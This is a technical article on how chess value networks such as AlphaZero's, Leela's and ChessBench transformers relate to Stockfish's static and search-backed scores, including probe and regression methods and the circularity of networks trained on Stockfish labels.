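# Comparing chess value networks with static and search-backed Stockfish scores

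## What static evaluation, search and a value network each compute

A chess program judges a position by giving it a number. For most of the field's history, people wrote the rule for that number by hand. The rule counted the pieces, added something for a well-placed rook and subtracted something for an exposed king. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess engine, and the open-source Leela Chess Zero instead use a value network, a neural network that takes a position and predicts the result of the game. Its number usually follows the handwritten score but also differs from it, sometimes by a lot. The network may judge positions better than the handwritten rule does, or it may have learned to predict the results of tactics, such as the coming loss of a queen, which an ordinary engine finds by trying moves and a count of the pieces doesn't include. The question is how much of the difference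 comes from tactics.

### Static evaluation

A static evaluation is a score that a program computes from the position on the board, without playing out any moves. The information theorist Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave an early formula for one:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M is mobility, measured as the number of legal moves. The king has a weight of 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

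The handcrafted terms of a static score are the parts designed by humans. Stockfish, the strongest of the conventional engines, long had an elaborate set of them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page, these included material, mobility, space, pawn structure and king safety, and Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, dropped this classical evaluation in favour of a small neural network. A static score from a recent Stockfish is therefore itself the output of a network, and breaking a score down into handcrafted terms requires an older version.

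Engines usually report scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, while a value network reports an expected result. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert one to the other with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn converts to about 59%, three pawns to 75%, and a queen (900 centipawns) to 96.5%. A second extra queen adds only about three percentage points. If a comparison ignores this curve, the network's and engine's scores will appear to disagree in every lopsided position merely because they are on different scales.

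### Shannon's condition

Shannon wrote that evaluation functions like his "can only be applied in relatively quiescent positions", meaning positions with no exchange or forcing sequence under way. His example is a trade of queens, in which White takes Black's queen and Black recaptures on the next move. A formula that scores the position between the two captures puts White nine points ahead, even though the recapture will make the material level again.

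He considered adding terms for exchanges in progress but thought it better to examine the specific variations. In an appendix, he wrote that the evaluation function should cover effects that last longer than the variations the program calculates, such as pawn structure. He left out forks, discovered checks and pins by a piece of lower value because calculation handles them better. He admitted that there was no sharp distinction between lasting effects and those best left to calculation, and his own list includes attacks on squares next to the king and some pins. Stockfish's handcrafted terms also include both kinds, and version 8 has a separate score for threats.

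Static evaluation is therefore not meant to score positions in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example, the Lichess formula converts the material count into a 96.5% chance of winning for White, while a competent value network should put the position near 50%. The whole difference comes from one recapture, so it would be wrong to attribute it to subtle positional understanding by the network. A set of positions sampled from ordinary games will contain plenty like this unless someone filters them out.

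### Search

Minimax search is the standard way to account for future moves. The program plays out the legal moves, then the replies, and so on down to some limit, and applies the static evaluation to the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, keeping the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and the position is worth +1.

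Written out, with S₀(P) = f(P), the score at depth d is

S_d(P) = max S_{d−1}(P′) if White is to move, and min S_{d−1}(P′) if Black is,

where P′ runs over the positions one move away. S_d is a search-backed score: a static evaluation of some later position, passed back to the present one. The search depth d counts plies, single moves by one side. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position the tree grows by a factor of roughly a thousand for each pair of moves. Shannon reckoned that three moves by each side would mean 10⁹ evaluations, more than 16 minutes' work even at a microsecond apiece. Modern engines skip most of the tree and follow some lines well past the limit, which makes the depth they report a nominal one.

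A search can miss a loss that lies just beyond the point where it stops. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and attributed it to the interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, describes how the program inserts delaying moves that push an inevitable loss of material past its maximum depth, where the search does not detect it. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells a case from Berliner's thesis in which Black's pawns are bound to win a white bishop on a4. Any human player recognizes this at once, but a program that looks three plies ahead may not, because a threat, the reply to it and one more move use up all three.

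Quiescence search is the usual remedy for the most common form of the problem. When the main search reaches its limit, the engine continues with a short search, mainly of captures, until the position is quiet enough for a static evaluation. Shannon had already sketched the idea with a second function, g(P), which equals 1 if, for example, a piece is attacked by one of lower value or by more pieces than defend it. The program would extend a line until g(P) fell to 0, going at least two moves and never more than about ten. Quiescence search removes the false queen advantage in the exchange above. It doesn't address quiet moves that threaten mate, and it still leaves a horizon because the engine has to stop somewhere.

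The boundary between tactics and position depends on how far one can search. Chess is finite, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a search to the end of the game would need no evaluation. Shannon put the number of variations at around 10¹²⁰, which makes such a search impractical. "Positional" advantages are therefore consequences too distant for anyone to calculate.

### The value network and the regression

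McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a typical network of this type. The network takes the position as an array of numbers and passes it through 20 blocks of layers to two output branches, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move. The value head gives a number v between −1 and 1, the expected result of the game.

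A forward pass is one run of this arithmetic from input to output. It takes the same number of steps however simple or complicated the position is, and it doesn't play out any moves. When AlphaZero plays a game, a tree search calls the network repeatedly. This comparison uses the value from a single pass, without the search.

McGrath and colleagues give a reason to expect AlphaZero's value to reflect tactics. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the remaining captures. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its static evaluation can safely leave those captures out. On this account, the two evaluations would differ in positions with unfinished exchanges even if they agreed on every quiet position.

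To measure the difference one fits a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others with weights chosen to make the errors small. McGrath and colleagues predict the value from handcrafted terms in the form

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where the c's are scores for such things as material and king safety, the w's and b are the fitted numbers, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. What is left over in a given position, v − v̂, is the residual. The usual summary over many positions is R-squared:

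R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

with v̄ the average value. Perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. The static gap is 1 − R², the share of variance in the network's value that the handcrafted terms leave unexplained. If R² came to 0.7 (an invented figure), the gap would be 0.3.

The size of the gap depends on the positions as well as on the network. A simple count of material will look better than it is if the sample is full of games that one side has already won. Some of the gap may also come from simple rules that a weighted sum cannot express, rather than from tactics or superior judgement. For example, an exposed king matters more while the queens are still on the board, and a network that had learned just this textbook rule would also leave a residual.

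### Amortized tactics and look-ahead

To amortize a computation is to do most of the work in advance so that each later use takes less. Ruoss and colleagues did this by having Stockfish 16 search positions from 10 million human games, at 50 milliseconds for each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, equivalent to roughly 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. They then trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the scores directly. Their largest model plays without searching, yet it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 99.8% for the Stockfish that had supplied the scores. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would close the remaining gap.

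Amortized tactics are tactical consequences that a network predicts in one pass because it learned during training what search or play would reveal. Training on game results, like training on search scores, could in principle produce them, because players who leave queens hanging tend to lose.

This is a claim about the network's output, and the results of Ruoss and colleagues don't show whether the network looks ahead, that is, whether it represents particular future moves somewhere in its layers and uses them to arrive at its answer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the alternative with a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network might favour forks purely because of their geometry, without representing the capture that comes next, and its output would still agree with a search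 that had gone through the moves.

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's policy network. On puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, they could decode the player's next move after the current one from the network's internal activations. Disturbing the activations on that later move's destination square made the network worse at choosing the current move. They don't claim that this happens in every position, and they tested look-ahead along a single line of play, not whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the behaviour varies strongly from one position to another.

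A network can look ahead correctly and still give the wrong answer, just as it might give the right one without looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output rejects it. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were present in these positions too, with somewhat weaker causal effects. Comparing a network's value with Stockfish's scores therefore tests the network's output, while studying its internal computation requires experiments like those of Jenner and colleagues.

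### Three scores in order

The comparison takes the network's value and three Stockfish scores for each position: the static score S₀, the quiescence score S_q, and the score S_D from a deeper search. The deeper search score minus the static score is the search correction, and it splits into two parts:

S_D − S₀ = (S_q − S₀) + (S_D − S_q)

The part in the first bracket comes mostly from captures already available in the position. The rest comes from what a longer search finds, such as checks, quiet threats, combinations and slow manoeuvres. This interpretation holds only if the same static evaluation is used at the end of every line. If S₀ comes from an old Stockfish and S_D from a new one, the correction mixes the effect of search with the effect of changing the evaluator.

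The scores should enter the regression from shallow to deep. The deep search score S_D also reflects pending captures, such as that of a hanging queen, so if it goes in first, the quiescence score S_q will seem to add almost nothing. Entering S_q before S_D shows how much of the static gap disappears once the captures are resolved, before any deeper calculation. The S_q step is also easier to interpret. If S_q accounts for part of the gap, the natural explanation is simple tactics, whereas an improvement that appears only at depth 20 might come from a weak pawn that is lost ten moves later.

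## The AlphaZero regressions on Stockfish 8's static evaluation

McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in PNAS in 2022, contains two regressions that are easy to confuse because both relate AlphaZero's network to Stockfish 8's static evaluation. The activation probe predicts Stockfish's static score from the activations in AlphaZero's layers. The value regression predicts AlphaZero's value from Stockfish's handcrafted terms. Only the value regression is directly relevant to the static gap, but the most suggestive evidence of tactics, a handful of positions in which White can take Black's queen, comes from the activation probe.

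### The activation probe

As a position passes through AlphaZero's 20 blocks, each block turns one long list of numbers, the activations, into another. A probe is a small formula that researchers fit afterwards to read some quantity off that list, leaving the network itself unchanged. For quantities on a continuous scale, McGrath and colleagues used a weighted sum, g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations after a given block. They chose the weights to minimize

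Σ(g(z) − c)² + λΣ|w|,

with c the quantity to predict. The λ term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to zero.

The researchers drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, computed AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's scores for every position, and removed duplicates. They then sampled 100,000 of the remaining positions to fit the probes and 30,000 to test them. They fitted a separate probe for each block at each of a series of snapshots from the network's million-step training run. They chose Stockfish 8, already an old version, so that readers could compare the results with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's chess.

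A probe for Stockfish's total static score reaches an R² above 0.75 on the test positions after ten blocks of the trained network. For many of the quantities tested, the same kind of probe did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so the information became easy to read off only with training.

The static gap is the share of variance in AlphaZero's value that the handcrafted terms miss. Subtracting 0.75 from 1 gives a different quantity, the share of variance in Stockfish's score that a weighted sum of activations misses, and neither figure can be calculated from the other. A network can contain information that its value head hardly uses. Stockfish's imbalance term, which adjusts the piece count for combinations such as a pair of bishops, seems to be an example. A probe can recover it from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one, and its weight in the value regression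 is close to zero.

The probe's fit to Stockfish's threats term also worsens, after first improving as AlphaZero gets stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, the material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Perhaps the late blocks replace a count of the pieces on the board with an estimate of which ones will survive. McGrath and colleagues give a less specific explanation for the later blocks in general, which is that they either select a move or compute something outside the list of concepts. The probes don't distinguish between these possibilities.

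### The queen captures

The probe for the total score was most accurate at block 10 after a million training steps. To find its worst mistakes there, the researchers selected the test positions with squared errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's static score. An appendix to the preprint by McGrath and colleagues shows that Stockfish's score was below zero in all 12, and White could take Black's queen in each.

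The PNAS version describes the capture as a recapture within an exchange, which would account for the scores. If Black's queen has just taken White's, a static count puts Black a queen ahead, as in Shannon's example with the colours reversed, but White evens the material by recapturing on the next move. The estimate from AlphaZero's activations is closer than the static score to the evaluation after that recapture.

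The 12 positions are the ones where a probe halfway through the network failed to reproduce Stockfish's score. The analysis doesn't use the output of AlphaZero's value head, so it can't show whether that output accounts for the recapture, though it would be surprising if it didn't.

Selecting outliers by squared error also favours queens, because it picks out the largest swings in the score, and capturing a queen changes the score more than any other capture. A mistake about a pending exchange of pawns would never reach the top 0.05%. McGrath and colleagues could have checked how often a queen can be captured in the positions that the probe got right, since "can the playing side capture the opponent's queen" was one of their own concepts, but they don't report this comparison. Still, 12 out of 12 is hard to put down to chance, because in most positions from human games neither side can simply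 take a queen. The pattern is probably real, but it covers only 0.04% of the test set and doesn't show what the ordinary, smaller errors consist of.

### Fixed depth or a fixed budget

McGrath and colleagues attribute the outliers to a difference in search. Stockfish plays out an exchange before scoring the position, while AlphaZero can stop halfway through. They write that AlphaZero's simulations "run to fixed depth", so the network has to encode "some minimal form of look ahead".

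The remark about fixed depth doesn't fit the search that the preprint describes, which has a fixed budget of 800 simulations per move but searches some lines deeper than others. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing moves by the policy head's probabilities and the values found so far, until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated. It runs the network on that position and passes the value back up the tree. It can follow a promising run of captures many plies deep and give a bad move only one simulation. Spread evenly, 800 simulations wouldn't cover the roughly 900 positions two plies ahead.

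The argument still holds after this correction and may be stronger. The network scores every new position when the search first reaches it, including the one where one queen has been captured and the other is about to be. If the search stopped at a fixed depth, the network would have to score half-finished exchanges only at the last ply. A network that misjudged such positions would mislead the search until later simulations found the recapture. Training also teaches the network to account for the recapture, because the value head learns from the final result of the game, which comes long after it.

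AlphaZero's value probably takes account of pending captures, but it is unclear how far ahead. An exchange of queens takes one more move to resolve, and a network could handle it by learning that a piece that has just captured on a defended square is usually captured in turn.

### The mate-threat probe

McGrath and colleagues cite another result as evidence of lookahead. They fitted a yes-or-no probe for whether the opponent could checkmate the playing side in one move. They used equal numbers of yes and no examples and scaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. Accuracy rises throughout the network, whereas accuracy for many other concepts levels off by about the tenth block. They conclude that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

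"Arguably" is warranted because a network could recognize the pattern without representing the move, as with the knight fork in the previous section. Here the pattern might be a boxed-in king and a queen that can reach a protected square beside it. A successful probe shows that the answer is available in the activations, but not how the network computed it or whether the output depends on it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such methods capture correlation, not causation. Causal evidence came later, from Jenner and colleagues' experiments on Leela.

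### The value regression

McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from six of Stockfish 8's terms (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats), using the tanh formula from the previous section. They divided each term by its standard deviation to put the weights on a common scale, and fitted the formula to 100,000 positions at each snapshot of training.

An earlier, simpler regression used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, on positions where at least one of these differed. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the regression's weights, measured in pawns, had come close to the values that beginners learn.

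With the six terms, the weights emerge in this order:

| Training steps | Weights in the value regression |
|---|---|
| 0 | None differs significantly from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space differ from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility also differ from zero |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially; imbalance gets a small weight and soon loses it |

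Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared snapshots of the network by studying games between them before he saw any of these results. He thought that the network at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, which it lacked at 16,000, and that the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety. Both observations agree with the table. At 128,000 steps he also saw a much deeper understanding of which attacks would succeed and which would fail. The value regression is poorly suited to detecting that kind of progress, because a weight on king safety measures how much an exposed king matters on average. Two networks could have the same weight even if one was far better at judging whether a particular attack works.

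The sizes of the weights are also hard to interpret. Before training, the value head's outputs carry no information about who is winning, and as it learns, they spread towards −1 and 1. Because the weights are inside a tanh, they have to grow to fit these more extreme values. Part of the growth after 32,000 steps may therefore reflect the wider spread of outputs rather than a new reliance on mobility or threats. The order in which the terms appear is safer evidence than the size of their weights.

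The activation probe used squared errors, but for the value regression McGrath and colleagues minimized the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute errors Σ|v − v̂|. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the formula misses the value by 1.0 in one position and by 0.1 in each of ten others. The large miss counts for as much as the ten small ones together under the L1 loss, and for ten times as much under squared error. The L1 fit is therefore more likely to leave a few positions badly wrong, and positions in the middle of a queen exchange are good candidates. This makes the weights a better description of ordinary positions. However, an R² calculated from this fit, on the positions used to fit it, can't be higher than the R² of the same formula fitted by least squares, so the static gap would look somewhat larger than it would with a least-squares fit.

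No R² is on record for how much of the value's variance the six terms explain. McGrath and colleagues give the weights in section 4.6 of the preprint, but they report no R² there, in the appendices, or in the main text of the PNAS article. The weights alone don't determine the share of variance explained. Material could have by far the largest weight whether the formula explained 90% of the variance or 40% (both figures are invented). The study therefore doesn't measure the static gap.

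### Tactics inside the static score

The explained part, whatever its size, includes some tactical information. Stockfish 8's threats term gives bonuses for attacks on enemy pieces, including those that are undefended or attacked by a less valuable piece, which are signs that a capture may be coming. The term correlates with what a short search would find. But it doesn't calculate whether the capture succeeds, and its bonus is small compared with the value of a queen, which is why Stockfish's static score could still be so wrong in the 12 outliers.

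Threats is the most obvious of the static terms that encode short tactics, but others do too. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on an engine that learned its own evaluation function, breaks Stockfish's evaluation of that time into nine parts. King safety depended on the number and closeness of the attackers. Mobility, which most players would call a positional term, excluded squares controlled by less valuable enemy pieces, so a queen got no credit for a square where a knight could capture it on the next move.

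The value regression gives threats a weight clearly above zero, so the static terms already explain some of AlphaZero's sensitivity to tactics. If search scores later account for half of the static gap (another invented figure), that half covers only tactics the threats term missed, and the total contribution of tactics would be larger. Fitting the regression with and without threats would give only a rough estimate of how much larger, because mobility and king safety would absorb some of the effect of threats when that term was dropped.

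### Later work

Published replications of the value regression are hard to find, though one may exist under another description. The closest work is by Sandmann and colleagues, who applied Stockfish 8's terms to Leela. They examined which terms the move preferences at each layer favour, and found that the late layers shift increasingly towards safety and away from aggression. This finding concerns the policy head and can't stand in for a result about the value head, because their results also show that the two heads' outputs differ on tactics even though they share the same layers. In 97.0% of the puzzles where Leela's final policy rejects a winning move that an earlier layer had favoured, the value head rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move.

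Research on AlphaZero itself has moved away from these regressions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a follow-up from the same group, looks for concepts that the network has and human players lack, so it starts from the network rather than a list of handcrafted terms.

Outsiders can't easily calculate the missing static gap for AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues state that sharing the code and the network's weights "would be technically infeasible at present", so anyone who wants to measure the gap has to use a different network.

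## Choosing the network by what its value was trained to predict

A substitute for AlphaZero needs public weights and an output that scores the position, and several networks have both. They differ mainly in their labels, the numbers their values were trained to predict. If a network's labels were Stockfish search scores, a close match between the network and Stockfish's search is unsurprising.

### Game results and search scores

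Leela Chess Zero's networks learn from games that Leela plays against itself, choosing each move with a tree search guided by the current network. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, the value head learns to predict the game's final result from each position. The label is a win, a draw or a loss, not an engine's score for the position, so search affects it only through the quality of the moves. The policy head learns from the search more directly, since its labels are the shares of visits that the search gave to each move.

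Game results are noisy labels, because a winning position may still end in a draw. This noise averages out over millions of games, but it probably affects which tactics the value head learns best, since winning a queen nearly always changes the result and winning a pawn in a drawn endgame often doesn't.

The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues learn from Stockfish 16's scores instead. Stockfish had a time limit of 50 milliseconds for each score rather than a fixed search depth, so it looked further ahead in simple positions than in complicated ones. Every forced mate counted as a 100% chance of winning. Losing a pawn does affect these labels, even if the game would have been drawn anyway.

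Stockfish replaced its classical evaluation with a small network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Ruoss and colleagues say it was trained on the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. Such estimates are usually understood to come from searches of moderate depth, but Ruoss and colleagues don't give a depth, and the training method may differ between versions. If the labels do come from search, NNUE's static score already contains some amortized tactics, which would make it a poor baseline and a poor choice of network to study.

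Fitting an evaluation to search is older than any of these networks. In 2009 Joel Veness, David Silver and colleagues published TreeStrap, an algorithm that adjusts an evaluation function so that its static score for each position in a search tree moves towards the score the search found there, which pushes the search correction towards zero.

| Network | What the value learns to predict | Stockfish scores as labels? |
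|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Leela | Result of a game played with the network's own search | No |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformers | Stockfish 16's score after 50 milliseconds of search | Yes |
| NNUE, as Ruoss and colleagues describe it | Value estimates of an earlier Stockfish | Yes |

### Why Stockfish labels make the test circular

Suppose a network has learned to predict the search-backed score S_D, and put all the scores on the same scale. Its value is then v = S_D + ε, where ε is whatever error remains after training. The distances from the two Stockfish scores are

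v − S_D = ε,

v − S₀ = (S_D − S₀) + ε.

The static score differs from the network's value by the search correction plus the error ε. The searched score will therefore fit better on average, unless the network learned only the static part of its labels, in which case ε cancels the correction. The regression would show that training had worked, which is useful to know about a small network, but it would explain little about why values and static scores differ in general.

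*Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (Maesumi, 2020) is an early example of the problem. It describes a network trained on some 20 million positions that Stockfish 11 had scored at depth 12. The paper reports an average error of 85 centipawns and concludes that the network has encoded some look-ahead, since the labels came from depth 12. Agreement with depth-12 scores doesn't establish this, because in a quiet position the static score and the depth-12 score may be nearly the same, and a network with no tactical knowledge could match both. Testing the claim requires comparing the network's error with that of a static evaluation on the same positions.

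The figure of 85 centipawns is also doubtful. Maesumi capped the scores at ±5,000 centipawns, divided them by 5,000, and found a mean squared error of 0.017. Multiplying 0.017 by 5,000 gives 85, but taking the square root first gives an error of about 650 centipawns. Positions with a forced mate probably account for much of that, and the typical error may be far smaller.

Sabatelli, Bidoia and colleagues, in *Learning to Evaluate Chess Positions with Deep Neural Networks and Limited Lookahead*, had earlier trained networks on about three million positions labelled by Stockfish with its search. They took the square root of their best result, 0.0016, and interpreted it as 0.04 centipawns. But they had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the error is 4% of the whole range, and its size in centipawns depends on the original range. Small errors in studies like these are weak evidence that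 a network has learned to predict the results of a search.

A Leela network's value could turn out closer to Stockfish's static score, closer to its searched score, or far from both. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a position where the value from a network trained on Leela's games was far from Stockfish's searched score. Leela had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, in a game it was otherwise losing to Stockfish. The network gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still gave a score of seven pawns in its own favour. Its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. A network that had learned Stockfish's scores perfectly would have made the same mistake.

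Leela's value head was trained only on how its games ended. It isn't independent of search, since search chose the moves in those games, but that search was Leela's own. If Leela's value matches Stockfish's score when a queen is hanging, the likely reason is that such positions lead to lost games. The comparison is meant to detect this kind of learning, so a Leela network gives the more informative test.

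### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues released their data and networks in 2024 as ChessBench. Stronger networks have appeared since, but ChessBench is still useful here because its experiments vary the labels and the network separately.

The data contain two kinds of score. A state-value measures how good a position is, and there are about 530 million of these. An action-value measures how good the position is after a particular legal move. Ruoss and colleagues trained predictors of both kinds. Each predictor divides the range from 0% to 100% into bins (128 in the main models) and assigns a probability to each bin. The average score is calculated from these probabilities.

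The main models all predict action-values. On the 10,000 puzzles, a network with 9 million parameters (adjustable numbers) solved 88.9%, one with 136 million solved 94.5%, and the largest, with 270 million, solved 95.4%. The largest also earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, based on an informal analysis by a chess National Master: the models make occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do.

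In a smaller experiment with 9-million-parameter networks and data from one million games, the action-value predictor solved 83.3% of puzzles and the state-value predictor 77.5%. The action-value predictor had about 30 times as many training examples, because every position has many legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues trained both on 40 million examples, the resulting players were equally strong within the margin of error, so the amount of data seems to explain the difference.

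The state-value predictor is more convenient to compare with Stockfish because it takes a position and returns its score in one pass. With an action-value predictor, one would have to run the network on every legal move and take the best score, or give it the previous position and the move just played. The second method needs only one pass, but the network also has to infer the resulting position.

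Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Search repeats the same steps, and they reasoned that a network with more layers might learn to carry out more of those steps in sequence.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
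| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The paper concludes that more layers help up to about 16. The large improvement from four layers to eight would be expected if tactics took several steps to compute. But that explanation doesn't predict that the four-layer network would do worse than the two-layer one, as it did. Perhaps the four-layer network just trained badly. When the parameter count is fixed, networks with different numbers of layers also differ in width, and some shapes are easier to train than others. The ablation is therefore weak evidence for step-by-step computation, and no evidence that the steps resemble a search through moves.

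Another experiment varied how long Stockfish searched to produce each label. Searching ten times as long made no visible difference to the networks' puzzle scores, although longer searches might be expected to put more tactics into the labels. With 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds per label, the networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of puzzles. Stockfish already solves nearly all the puzzles at 50 milliseconds per move, so longer searches may have had little to add. A network of 9 million parameters may also have been unable to learn more from better labels.

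Because of the circularity, a ChessBench network has one good use in the comparison, which is to check the procedure (this is a proposal, not something Ruoss and colleagues did). Its value should match searched scores better than static ones. If the measurement doesn't show this, the first thing to suspect is a mistake such as a reversed sign or a wrong conversion between scales.

### Chessformer and "value only" play

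*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent playing results for a Leela-type network. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million parameters, on self-play games from a Leela training run of April 2024. An earlier network played those games, using about 600 evaluations per move. Leela-CF learned to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search preferred. To measure its play without a tree search, Monroe and colleagues made two players from it. Leela-CF-policy plays the move with the highest probability from the policy head, and Leela-CF-value plays the move that leads to the best value.

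They tested both on the ChessBench puzzles and in a tournament, along with Leela-CNN, an older Leela network. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF-policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF-value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
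| Leela-CNN-policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN-value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |

The ChessBench network solved slightly fewer puzzles in this test than the 95.4% that Ruoss and colleagues measured. Monroe and colleagues fixed its rating at its earlier value to anchor the scale. They also say that scores on these puzzles are approaching saturation, which leaves little room to tell the best networks apart.

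The last column shows that "value only" play takes more than one forward pass. Leela-CF-value makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the resulting position, and compares the values. Monroe and colleagues estimate 20 legal moves per position, so choosing a move takes 152 billion operations instead of 7.6 billion. Ruoss and colleagues had measured a similar difference in time for AlphaZero's network, which took 4.5 milliseconds to choose a move by policy and 127 by value. They still classed both methods as playing without search.

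Monroe and Chalmers are more exact when they describe this way of playing as "emulating a search of depth 1". If v(P) is the value for the player to move, the player effectively calculates

V₁(P) = max of −v(P′)

over the positions P′ one move away. The minus sign is there because it is the opponent's turn in P′. This is the minimax formula with d = 1 and the network in place of the static evaluation.

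Tactics are easier to score one ply later. Suppose White can take an undefended queen. To score the position correctly in a single pass, the network has to recognize that the capture is available. The "value only" player runs the network on the position after the capture, where a plain count of material would be enough to prefer that move. The network still has to judge whether Black can recapture, but the tactics are one ply shorter.

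The 97.2% therefore can't be taken as the accuracy of the value from a single pass. The 93.5% for Leela-CF-policy comes from a single pass, but it tests the policy head, which learned from the search's preferred moves. A single value for the current position doesn't choose a move, so no puzzle score or rating can measure it directly. Playing results show that Leela-CF's values put neighbouring positions in roughly the right order. A regression on Stockfish's scores also depends on the sizes of the values, which these tests don't measure.

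### Reading out the value

Leela's value head gives three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. The usual way to turn them into one number between −1 and 1 is

v = P(win) − P(loss).

Using v alone discards the chance of a draw. A dead draw has v = 0, and so does a hypothetical position where each side wins half the time. Engine scores also distinguish these cases poorly, since both might be 0.00. It is sensible to use v for the regression but keep the win, draw and loss probabilities, to check later whether large residuals come mainly from sharp positions with few draws.

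The single number can reflect more than a count of the pieces. In an example from Monroe and Chalmers, Leela, playing Black against Stockfish, pushed a pawn that trapped White's rook. Just before that move, their network gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 5.6% chance of losing, so v was about 0.35. When they removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the chances became 17.1% and 5.2%, and v fell to 0.12, even though Black was better off by a pawn.

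Some networks have several value heads, and the choice between them can bring back part of the circularity. The networks of Monroe and Chalmers have three. The first predicts the result of the game and is the right one for the comparison. The second predicts the reward estimate produced during self-play. The third, called "short-term", predicts a running average of future rewards with an expected depth of 6, which is close to predicting the evaluation a few moves later, as a search does. The estimates come from Leela rather than Stockfish, so the problem is milder than with ChessBench, but a match with Stockfish's search would still be less surprising than one from the result head.

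The right conversion from centipawns to win probability also depends on the training labels. The Lichess formula converts a three-pawn lead into a 75% chance of winning, while Monroe and Chalmers write that a Stockfish score of +3 corresponds roughly to more than 99%. To reach 99% at three pawns, the Lichess curve would have to be about four times as steep. The formula is exactly right for a ChessBench network, because Ruoss and colleagues used it to make the labels. Leela's value predicts the results of games between strong engines, which seldom waste such a lead, so the curve is probably too flat for it. Fitting the slope of the tanh regression to the data corrects for this, since the Lichess formula is the same tanh curve with its slope fixed at 0.00184 per centipawn.

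Sandmann and colleagues report that the Leela network they studied takes as input the current position and the seven before it, as well as castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move rule. Two identical boards can therefore get different values if the preceding moves were different. The history may also make some tactics easier to evaluate. If the previous position has a white queen where a black one now stands, the input indicates that an exchange has begun and that a recapture is likely, information that Stockfish's handcrafted terms lack.

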